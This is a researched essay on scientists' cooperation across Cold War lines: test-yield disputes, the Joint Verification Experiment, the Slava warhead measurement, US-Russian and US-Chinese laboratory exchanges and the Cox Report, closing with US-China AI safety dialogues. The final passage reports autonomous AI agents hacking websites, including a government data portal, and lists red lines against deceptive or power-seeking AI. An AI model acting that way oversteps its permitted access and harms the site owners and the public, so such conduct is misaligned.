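Accurate measurements mattered because the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of cheating on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the treaty in 1974, and it limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, suggest that the negotiators chose this limit to suit the American weapons programme. The director of the American arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Then Henry Kissinger learned overnight that the secretary of defence insisted on at least 150. Neither side ratified the treaty for sixteen years, but both said they were keeping to it.

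Analysts abroad estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the magnitude of its tremor, using the kind of formula that the experts had disputed in 1959. But magnitude depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much more of the signal than the mantle beneath Kazakhstan, so the same bomb looks bigger when it is tested in Kazakhstan.

Later cooperation between Russian and American seismologists made it possible to put numbers on the difference. National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives these formulas for the magnitude, *M*, of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

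- Nevada: *M* = 3.87 + 0.86 log *Y*
- East Kazakhstan: *M* = 4.45 + 0.77 log *Y*

A Soviet test exactly at the legal limit would have a yield of 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the second formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176, or 6.126. An analyst who knows only the Nevada formula will calculate from that magnitude that log *Y* = (6.126 − 3.87) / 0.86 = 2.623, and will report a yield of about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the limit.

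| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Kazakhstan formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 79 kilotons | 23 kilotons |
| 5.8 | 175 kilotons | 57 kilotons |
| 6.0 | 300 kilotons | 103 kilotons |
| 6.126 | 420 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The formulas apply to yields below 150 kilotons, so the larger Nevada figures are only approximate. The United States kept its own constants secret. In 1977 the scientific panel of the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests unanimously accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. But to avoid underestimating Soviet bombs, it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

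The same formulas differ by 0.384 of a magnitude at 150 kilotons. If an analyst subtracts only half of that, 0.192, from the signal of a 150-kiloton Soviet test and then applies the Nevada formula, the estimate is about 250 kilotons, so a test that complied with the treaty would still look like a serious violation. Van der Vink and Paine blame the inadequate correction for the American government's repeated charges, between 1981 and 1990, that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

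The accusers saw the correction as the scandal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, thereby making tests of around 300 kilotons legal on paper. A 1965 American test on the Alaskan island of Amchitka is good evidence against this. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula then in use put it at 300. The test took place nine years before the treaty was signed, so no one had a diplomatic reason to explain away the difference.

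Yield estimates were also subject to ordinary measurement error. In the 1970s American methods were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton bomb would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. He treated the edge of the range as a loophole for cheating, but a government that tested a 300-kiloton bomb would have had less than one chance in forty of seeing it measured at 150 or below, and an equal chance of seeing it measured above 600.

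Combining independent methods would have narrowed the range. If each of *n* methods has an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power 1/√*n*, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Combining methods does not reduce a bias that all the measurements share, such as the wrong correction for Kazakhstan.

Christopher Paine worked for NRDC, and Gregory van der Vink for a university consortium that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so both had a stake in the debate. But others agreed with them about the bias. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and the defence analyst Gerald Marsh also blamed geology for the "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests were estimated at above 150 kilotons, but random scatter would be expected to produce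 such estimates even if every test was legal. Seismology could not prove that every test was below the limit, but it gave no good reason to think that any was above it.

The obvious remedy was to measure a Soviet explosion of known yield and use it to calibrate the yield estimates for the others. The private stations could not do this, because the Soviets switched them off for every test. The treaty required the two governments to exchange such data, but only once they had ratified it.

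### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around a different method, CORRTEX. Operators drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments measure how quickly it shortens. Operators calculate the yield from the speed of the shock and the properties of the rock. Using CORRTEX in another country requires bringing equipment to its test site and learning a good deal about where the bomb is.

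At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed to try their methods on one explosion at each test site, a plan that became the Joint Verification Experiment. In January 1988 weapons staff visited each other's sites, and the Soviets toured a Los Alamos trailer full of CORRTEX equipment. By June there were 34 American technicians at Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American said his side had never before seen Soviet yields or rock samples.

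The United States exploded its bomb, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. According to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*, Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, sat in the control room 30 miles away with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists and worried that it might fizzle. The Soviets held their test near Semipalatinsk in September. Here laboratory employees did what private scientists could not. The official team put a cable beside the bomb, whereas NRDC's seismologists had to turn off instruments far from it.

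The Nevada result was embarrassing for the United States. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the American bomb at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS added that Soviet seismic stations, using the method the Americans considered unreliable, had put it at 140. The CORRTEX reading doesn't prove that the United States broke the treaty, because CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate only to within a factor of 1.3 and could easily overstate a legal test by that much. But the American government had been much less forgiving of high readings from Soviet tests.

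Private scientists gained little from the data. Soviet officials said the United States could publish the yields of the Soviet joint test and five earlier ones, but the American government refused. When NRDC and a group of lawyers sued for release of the yields, the Department of Energy argued that any Soviet consent was hearsay. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The choice of CORRTEX also suited people who opposed a test ban. CORRTEX needs weeks of preparation beside a bomb at a known location, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some American officials considered these limitations "virtues", because time spent on CORRTEX delayed tighter limits on testing. His account is hard to dismiss because he was describing former colleagues. The laboratory employees could get within metres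 of a Soviet bomb partly because their government had chosen an experiment that did not threaten American testing. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that the Soviet weapons community welcomed the experiment for the same reason.

The joint experiment served its official purpose. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules attached, in September 1990. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. In an interview published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Hecker described a steak dinner with the Soviets after the test. He remarked to the Russian beside him that everything had gone well. The man was unimpressed and said they should next do scientific experiments together.

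### Ten minutes beside a warhead

In the spring of 1988, on a flight home from the Nevada demonstration, Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test whether radiation detectors could tell if a ship was carrying nuclear weapons. Neither government had offered the other such a test. Sea-launched cruise missiles had become a sticking point in negotiations on long-range weapons. The US Navy vigorously opposed a ban on nuclear ones, and critics said nobody could verify it.

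Von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev had organised calculations that put the range of detectors at tens of metres. Another Soviet academician, Valeri Barsukov, claimed it was kilometres. Cochran thinks this disagreement may have been one reason for Velikhov's interest (*The Black Sea Experiment*, 2011). Before spending $70,000 on germanium detectors, Cochran telephoned Moscow to make sure he could point them at a real warhead, and Velikhov promised that he could.

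On 5 July 1989 the Soviet cruiser *Slava* lay off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed cruise missile in its launch tubes. Khariton, the head of the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that he had strenuously objected to providing the warhead, but Gorbachev had ordered the navy to do it anyway. Cochran's five-man team had no one from Los Alamos or Livermore, while the Soviet scientists included staff of the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons complex.

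One of the two American detectors had broken on the journey. The Americans set up the other on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. They had learned only the night before that they could record for no more than ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. By adding "setup" and "calibration" periods, they collected about 24 minutes of data.

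The gamma rays showed the presence of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main materials of nuclear weapons. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated that their detector could probably have identified these isotopes from four metres. The Soviet instruments gave mixed results.

| Instrument | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector | On the launch tube | Identified uranium and plutonium |
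| Soviet neutron detectors | On two passing helicopters | Detected the warhead from about 70 metres |
| Soviet gamma detector on a truck | On a ship alongside | Could not separate the warhead from the cruiser's own radioactivity |
| Soviet gamma telescope | On shore | Found nothing at that distance |

Barsukov was wrong that warheads could be detected from kilometres away, and even the successful detectors would probably not find a well-shielded one. The demonstration therefore resolved only part of the Navy's objection. Inspectors on board could check a missile in its launcher, but a government could still hide warheads.

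Khariton's worries had some basis. The American team wrote that such brief measurements did not reveal a warhead's detailed design. The Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this, and Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore had tested the claim by comparing the spectrum with a library of American designs. He heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon that relied on highly enriched uranium, though his account of their analysis is second-hand. Cochran did not think this harmed Soviet security, but he was not well placed to judge that. A weapons designer could learn more from the spectrum than a physicist without access to secret designs, who could honestly say that it revealed little.

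Months later, at the Kurchatov Institute, Cochran learned that the Soviets had been using the helicopter system to spy on American ships.

The *Slava* experiment does not fit the rule neatly. Private American scientists measured an operational warhead, while the US government opposed naval inspections and its weapons-laboratory staff took no part in the measurements. The scientists' private status helped because Washington did not have to offer a warhead in exchange. But they still needed Soviet permission, as in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet weapons establishment was unwilling and had to be ordered to cooperate.

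The experiment's effect on policy is doubtful. In the autumn of 1989, Cochran urged General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to make an agreement with the Soviets to remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships. Powell refused, partly because there was still no effective way to verify it. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each withdrew the weapons anyway, without verification. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) still cites the experiment as a case in which detectors found a real warhead.

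### Inside the closed towns

The proposal from the steak dinner in Nevada had to wait three years. By 1991 Russian laboratory directors had plans for joint research and wanted to exchange visits, but Hecker struggled to get permission for American weapons scientists to talk to them. The energy secretary, James Watkins, finally agreed in early December, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed, according to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*. By February 1992 the Russian directors were visiting Los Alamos and Livermore, and Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, were in Sarov and Snezhinsk, the homes of the two main Russian weapons laboratories.

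Sarov was the new name for Arzamas-16. The Pugwash scientists had never got its designers to a conference, but now those designers were hosting Hecker, the director of Los Alamos. The visit is the strongest example of the rule, because Hecker could not have accepted an invitation from Moscow without Watkins's approval, and a university physicist with no secrets would have had much less to offer the Russians.

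Even after approval, warhead designs remained Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, and the laboratories began with basic science, such as the physics of extremely strong magnetic fields. Once they trusted each other, they turned to protecting nuclear materials with better barriers and detectors at the sites and reliable records of how much plutonium and uranium each site held. Congress had separately created the Nunn–Lugar programme in 1991 to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, but it worked through agreements between governments. The laboratories had contacts from their joint science that a new official programme lacked, and Los Alamos National Laboratory described that science as a "springboard" for the work on nuclear materials.

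In 1993 the governments set up a joint programme to protect nuclear materials, and the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, diluted for use as reactor fuel. In 1994 the laboratories began working directly with each other on securing weapons-grade material, according to *Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* in Issues in Science and Technology. They eventually discussed the safety and security of warheads too. A participant quoted in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023), who had vetted projects for an international centre that funded former weapons scientists, said he could tell at once which were possible. He considered warhead safety important but not too sensitive for cooperation, a judgement he could make so confidently only because he knew the secrets.

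*Doomed to Cooperate* (Hecker, 2017) estimates that the collapsing Soviet state left behind tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and more than a million kilograms of the material used to make them. Hecker later wrote in *Epilogue* (2023) that none of the West's fears had come true. No one had stolen or sold a Russian weapon, and the losses of nuclear material had been minimal.

He credits the laboratories with a critical part in this, but he led the American side, and the absence of a disaster is poor evidence of what prevented one. Russian guards and officials had their own reasons to keep hold of the weapons. The work was also slow. After thirteen years and more than a billion dollars, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that plutonium and uranium were better guarded than before where the work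 was finished, and that specialists who knew how to handle them had planned the improvements together.

The collaboration lasted about two decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. Most of what remained ended when relations broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Hecker still thought cooperation necessary, but the laboratories could not continue it without their governments' consent, which they had also needed to begin it.

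## Weapon locks and the American–Chinese laboratory exchange

American and Russian laboratories could guard plutonium together without telling each other how their warheads worked. Some safety equipment is harder to share because it sits inside the weapon. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about these locks, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have been as dangerous to Americans as one launched on Khrushchev's orders. In the 1990s American weapons scientists tried to share other safety methods with China, but accusations of spying ended the work within a few years.

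### A lock with a code

The United States first wanted the locks for its weapons in Europe. In December 1960 a group from Congress visited NATO air bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft. Little except an American sentry with a rifle could have stopped an allied pilot from taking off. Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was already working on a coded switch. Jerome Wiesner recommended such locks to Kennedy, who ordered them for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

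The lock interrupts the electrical path that arms the weapon until the crew enters a code held by a higher command. If the code has four digits and a thief can try one combination every ten seconds, he can try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts, his chance of guessing it is one in 100,000.

A thief would do better to bypass a weapon's coded lock, so designers of later models put it deep inside the warhead, where he would have to take the weapon apart to reach it. An engineer can explain the principle of a coded lock in a minute without describing any real weapon, but he can hardly explain how to make it resist tampering without describing the inside of a warhead. That explanation could also help an enemy defeat American locks.

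### Telling the Soviet Union

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He explained what they were for and said the United States was using them, but the circuits, codes and protection against tampering stayed secret. Soviet officials could read the speech, as they could the one Roswell Gilpatric had given on accidental war that summer.

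Donald Brennan had discussed the idea with Lev Artsimovich and other Soviet participants at Pugwash a few months earlier. But only the American government could tell the Soviets that it was buying the locks, which was better evidence that it took the locks seriously.

The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it did not necessarily get the idea from the Americans. Soviet leaders had long kept many warheads apart from their missiles, under separate guard. Once they wanted missiles ready to fire with warheads attached, they needed another safeguard and could have thought of a lock themselves.

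Sharing even the idea of weapon locks carries some risk, because a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons among more units or keep more of them on alert. American officials accepted this risk with the Soviet Union, which was going to put missiles on alert anyway. Supplying the hardware would have been much harder, because the recipient would wonder whether a foreign lock contained a hidden way to disable the weapon. Pakistani officials worried about this when the United States offered to help secure their arsenal after 2001.

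### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), asks why some attempts to transfer nuclear safety and security technology succeed and others fail. His cases are American dealings with the Soviet Union, post-1991 Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding thinks governments' willingness to share explains only part of the difference, because a government may want to help and still be unable to. In his view, much also depends on how complex the technology is.

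A simple method, such as the principle of a coded lock, can spread through a speech, an article or a short conversation. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. To pass it on, specialists from both countries have to work side by side and trust each other enough to discuss what goes wrong. Security officers fear this sort of contact most. The Russian work on nuclear materials needed a great deal of it, and the laboratory scientists had built up trust through joint experiments before they started.

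Ding's argument explains why governments can share some safety technology without warm relations, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s was friendly, short of money and willing to accept American help. China was none of these to the same degree, so a programme there might have failed even if the technology had been simple. A lock's complexity also depends partly on what a government wants to achieve, since conveying the principle is simpler than ensuring that the other side's version resists tampering. A researcher who knows how a case turned out could easily classify the technology to fit the outcome. Success is also difficult to judge because outsiders rarely know what a nuclear state has installed in its weapons.

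The Chinese case is a useful test of the part of the argument about contact, because American and Chinese scientists had almost no existing relations to build on.

### China leaves Pugwash and comes back

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957. He was the only Chinese participant at two of the next three and led the Chinese delegation to Moscow in 1960. Barrett (2020) writes in *Minding the Gap* that Chinese foreign affairs officials chose him, prepared him and debriefed him afterwards, much as the Soviet Communist Party did with Soviet delegates.

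Even before the Moscow meeting, officials in Beijing had turned against the conferences, which they thought served Soviet, American and British interests. They sent a delegation only to appear united with the Soviet Union. Zhou supported the decision to withdraw, though he may have had little choice. The American organisers had also offended Beijing by breaking publicly with Cyrus Eaton, whose views on China were welcome there. In 1962 Chinese officials cited the break as proof of "reactionary" American influence.

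By the time China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964, it was ignoring every invitation. Alexander Rich, an American biophysicist active in Pugwash, was willing to drop the Pugwash name to get Chinese scientists to talk. He turned to Dorothy Hodgkin, an Oxford chemist and Nobel laureate with friends in China and good connections in Ghana, where her husband worked. She approached the Chinese ambassador in Accra, who suggested asking Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah. Nkrumah liked the idea. The plan was for Ghana's academy of sciences to invite everyone to a small meeting in early 1966, but a coup removed Nkrumah that February, and the Chinese embassy closed later that year. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed anyway, since the Americans wanted to discuss the Vietnam War and the Chinese bomb.

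The Cultural Revolution then cut off most contact. Hodgkin, by then the president of Pugwash, wrote to Zhou in 1977 encouraging him to attend that year's conference. Zhou replied that he was too busy repairing the damage radicals had done to education. Officials handled all his foreign mail, so she could learn little from the letter about what he thought. Pugwash learned more when he travelled. On 13 July 1979 Martin Kaplan of Pugwash met him, supposedly by chance, at lunch in the canteen at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Zhou took him aside on the pretext of explaining that he had no time to meet. In less than eight minutes he told Kaplan that an immediate return would cause great difficulties, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences.

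Another six years passed before Zhou led a delegation to the Pugwash conference at Campinas, Brazil, in July 1985, as part of a wider Chinese peace campaign. Soviet hostility had been one obstacle. In February 1979 the Soviet Pugwash committee had urged the organisation to protest to Beijing about China's invasion of Vietnam. The 1985 delegation included Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had helped to develop China's hydrogen bomb, and a representative of an organisation linked to the Communist Party. Zhou's speech followed official policy closely. He joined the Pugwash Council, and Beijing hosted the 1991 conference.

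Zhou passed on frank information only when he could speak in person, and he could not bring China back until its leaders wanted to return. But because Hodgkin and Kaplan had kept in touch, they knew whom to ask when that happened.

### The academy talks

The US National Academy of Sciences wanted a smaller and more technical conversation. Its Committee on International Security and Arms Control had been talking to Soviet scientists since the early 1980s. The committee's chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, had worked on the Manhattan Project and served on the President's Science Advisory Committee. He was also helping China build a particle collider in Beijing, so Chinese leaders had a good reason to receive him.

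On 23 May 1988, Panofsky met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts at the physics institute that was building the collider. In his diary, he called the names on the invitation list "somewhat frightening" (Wang, *Controlled Exchanges*, 2019). Yu Min, the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, attended, as did Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of the nuclear tests. The only other American was a student Panofsky had recruited to take notes.

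Panofsky argued that arms control could serve China's interests, and that the ABM Treaty was especially good for China because its small missile force could remain a deterrent as long as nobody built a large defence. The Chinese asked where his committee got its money and whether the American government listened to it. He replied that private foundations paid for the talks, that the committee reported to the government, and that he could not be certain it had influenced any decision. One of the Chinese said that if they took government money, they would not be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky had faced the same problem with the Soviets and did not think it made the talks worthless.

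He needed the approval of Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, who had stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, arranged for Zhu and Panofsky to have lunch the next day, and Zhu promised to do his best. Lee and Zhu had come to the United States in the same group of students in 1946, when the Nationalist government sent Zhu to learn how to make atomic bombs. American secrecy prevented that, and Zhu took a doctorate in nuclear physics at Michigan instead. When the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963, he wrote a report for the Chinese premier calling the ban "a big scam", because the superpowers had already done the atmospheric tests that China still needed.

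Wang suggests that Zhu had a practical motive. In 1986 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had ended atmospheric tests over the objections of the people who ran the weapons programme. Zhu and his colleagues expected the United States to push next for a ban on all tests, and they wanted to know what was coming.

Five months later Panofsky returned with a delegation for two days of unofficial talks with six Chinese specialists. The delegation included Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory who still held a senior post there. State Department officials briefed the delegation in Washington beforehand. May spoke about weapons in space and defended the ABM Treaty, but did not explicitly mention President Reagan's missile defence programme. Wang thinks he may have been careful because he worked for a government laboratory.

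Hu Side, a leader of the institute that did theoretical work on Chinese warheads, was able to explain to the Americans which treaties would restrain weapons designers, and why, without giving away a design. The Americans were interested in treaties that would lower the permitted size of underground tests. Hu said that a 10-kiloton limit would have little military meaning because the hard part of a hydrogen bomb is the primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest, and its yield is usually below 10 kilotons. Even a one-kiloton limit would allow useful experiments. He preferred deep cuts in the number of American and Soviet tests.

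Zhu had obtained permission for the talks from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Hu recalled in 2012 that the Chinese participants reported to Zhu every night and that Zhu suggested what they should ask and say next. At the closing banquet, Panofsky briefly summarized the discussions for Zhu and noted that Zhu did not seem interested in the details. Zhu had presumably heard them already in the nightly reports.

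The talks lapsed after the Chinese government's crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. They resumed in California in October 1991, when Zhu visited the United States for the first time since 1950. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Wang says the dialogue may have helped persuade the authorities to take these steps, but he can't prove it without better access to Chinese archives. The talks certainly gave China a group of weapons scientists who specialised in arms control.

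### The laboratories

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to put scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in touch with their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes the exchange that followed. Prindle managed Sandia's part of it, so she knew it well and had an interest in its survival.

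The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. Prindle calls the exchange unofficial because no government officials took part in the meetings. But the scientists worked full-time for weapons laboratories, and a group from six American government bodies, chaired by the State Department, gave them policy guidance and reviewed the results. On the Chinese side, the defence science commission that Zhu helped to run paid for the academy's work and gave final approval. Unlike the Russian programme, the exchange sent no American money abroad.

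| Subject | Joint work | Position in mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting nuclear material | Demonstration of sensors, measurements and record-keeping in a vault near Beijing | Due in July 1998 |
| Export controls | Workshop on how American weapons scientists advise on what to control | Held in August 1997 |
| Atmospheric modelling | Comparing methods of tracing airborne material back to its source | Under way |
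| Tracking nuclear material in transit | Adapting an American monitoring system for China | Due to start in November 1998 |
| Seismic signals from mining | Joint analysis to help tell mine blasts from nuclear tests | Declined by two Chinese institutes |

The projects dealt with guarding and counting nuclear material, not with locks for warheads. A country can do this well without revealing how it shapes the material into a bomb. For the vault demonstration, the Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided alarms, sensors and accounting software. Before that, Chinese and American specialists had worked side by side to draw up the technical specifications, the kind of contact Ding considers necessary for complex technology.

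Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from the weapons academy's base in Sichuan to attend the export workshop in Beijing. The Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. The workshop came too late to have produced the rules, but it may have helped the weapons scientists claim a role in applying them. One of the academy's representatives told the Americans that its experts knew the critical technologies and that "the government has to listen to us". The American embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme.

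The mining project failed because of secrecy. The weapons academy said the project lay outside its field. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the seismic data might help foreigners work out the yields of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, since American analysts had misjudged Soviet tests for years because they lacked such local data. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that a Chinese physicist, Yang Fujia, arranged for scientists and intelligence staff from Los Alamos and the Energy Department to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The United States later used what they learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels to estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

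American visitors were therefore collecting intelligence in China, and the Chinese had every reason to do the same in the United States.

### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. In October it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a classified report on 30 December, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a public version appeared on 25 May 1999. The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, which arms submarine-launched missiles.

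The committee also attacked the laboratory exchange in its report. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) reproduces the relevant passages. The committee said that senior managers of the Chinese weapons academy had visited American laboratories to collect intelligence, and that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions and target those who knew secrets. It acknowledged that the Energy Department considered some of its insights from the exchange unique, but complained that the government had never properly weighed the benefits against the risks.

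Di Capua, a physicist at Livermore, replied that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the beginning and acted to control it. He objected that the committee did not discuss these controls. This omission weakens the report considerably, because a reader cannot judge how dangerous a visit was without knowing what the visitors could see and who accompanied them. But controls on formal meetings cannot cover every private conversation, so the committee's worry had some basis.

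The exchange is much less likely to have been the source of the stolen secrets. The Chinese document that alerted American officials to the loss of W88 information dated from 1988, six years before Einhorn's request. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. They could not determine how much came from spying and how much from published sources, conversations with foreign scientists or China's own research. China could therefore have stolen important secrets even if none leaked through the exchange.

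*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) was the main scholarly rebuttal and appeared that December. May edited it and Di Capua wrote one of its four essays. Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying They Beg to Differ* notes that the committee had no nuclear weapons experts, and that the critics found errors in its claims about particular warheads and design codes. On missiles, they found no credible evidence of theft. Panofsky and May had taken part in the academy talks and Di Capua was defending his own laboratory, so they were hardly neutral, but they had the technical knowledge that the committee lacked. Even John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, asked readers to keep the facts in perspective in an article for the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*.

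### Wen Ho Lee

The search for the source of the W88 leak led the FBI to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Lee had visited Beijing in 1988 with the laboratory's permission. Ten years later he told investigators that Hu Side and another Chinese weapons scientist had come to his hotel room on that trip and asked him about a classified feature of warhead design. Lee said he had not answered, but he had not reported the approach at the time.

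If Lee's account is correct, Hu tried to get a secret from an American weapons designer the same year he discussed test limits with Panofsky's delegation. This incident supports the committee's general worry better than anything the committee wrote about the exchange. It does not show that Lee gave anything away, though he, like Oppenheimer, had damaged his position by reporting a contact late.

In December 1999 prosecutors indicted Lee for mishandling information about nuclear weapons, but they never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail, much of it in solitary confinement. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling information, and the government dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him for how he had been held. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reported that the espionage case was still unsolved and that the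 investigation had meanwhile shifted towards missile secrets and the Pentagon and its contractors.

The case continued to affect other laboratory employees after it ended. In the defence authorisation law for 2000, Congress moved the weapons laboratories into a new National Nuclear Security Administration within the Energy Department. It also restricted visits by citizens of countries the department considered sensitive, including China, and required background checks on these visitors. The department told cleared staff to report close and continuing contacts with citizens of these countries, and it gave polygraph tests to many employees with access to the most important secrets.

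The polygraph was a poor way to find spies. In 2002 the National Academies considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, so a person who failed would have roughly a one in 200 chance of being a spy. Laboratory scientists who talked with Chinese colleagues now faced more paperwork and suspicion, and they had no project to justify the conversations.

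### After 1999

The laboratory exchange lasted about four years and did not recover after it was suspended. Fifteen years into the suspension, Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang wanted to resume the exchange, beginning with less sensitive activities that would benefit both countries.

Some of the exchange's subject matter survived in other forms. A separate agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, which the two governments had been preparing since 1997, let specialists keep working on the security of nuclear and radioactive materials. *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China*, a 2011 Sandia paper, lists this work as continuing and the arms control exchange as past. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training and research centre near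 Beijing. The projects that lasted dealt with guards, detectors and record-keeping at civilian sites, where Chinese partners did not have to come from the weapons academy.

The academy talks also continued. They had never depended on access to the American laboratories, and their participants could stay in touch as private scientists when official relations were bad. In 2008 the two groups published a joint English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms. It was a modest result but useful to people who had argued through interpreters for years.

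Official cooperation on nuclear security later broke down too. NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, attributes this to strategic competition and says that experts have continued the discussions in unofficial meetings since 2018. On 28 and 29 July 2026 they met at the centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

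## AI scientist dialogues with China up to late 2026

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped working together in 1999, and there has never been a similar exchange on AI. Since 2023, scientists, most of them professors, have met privately. The two governments also hold official talks, which the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier took charge of in 2026. The scientists and the officials have few visible connections.

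### Four statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the nearest equivalent to the early Pugwash conferences. Four computer scientists convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang had been president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023), published by the non-profit that ran the meeting, listed informing "intergovernmental processes" among the meeting's purposes.

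The participants met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Noema article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the meeting at Bletchley Park, but that was where the summit was held. They called for coordinated global action on safety research and regulation.

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate, who had left Google the year before, joined the group for its second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. The participants were more specific this time and proposed "red lines" that no developer should cross. They wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. At least one company has since built a system that crossed the last of these lines. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents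 had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

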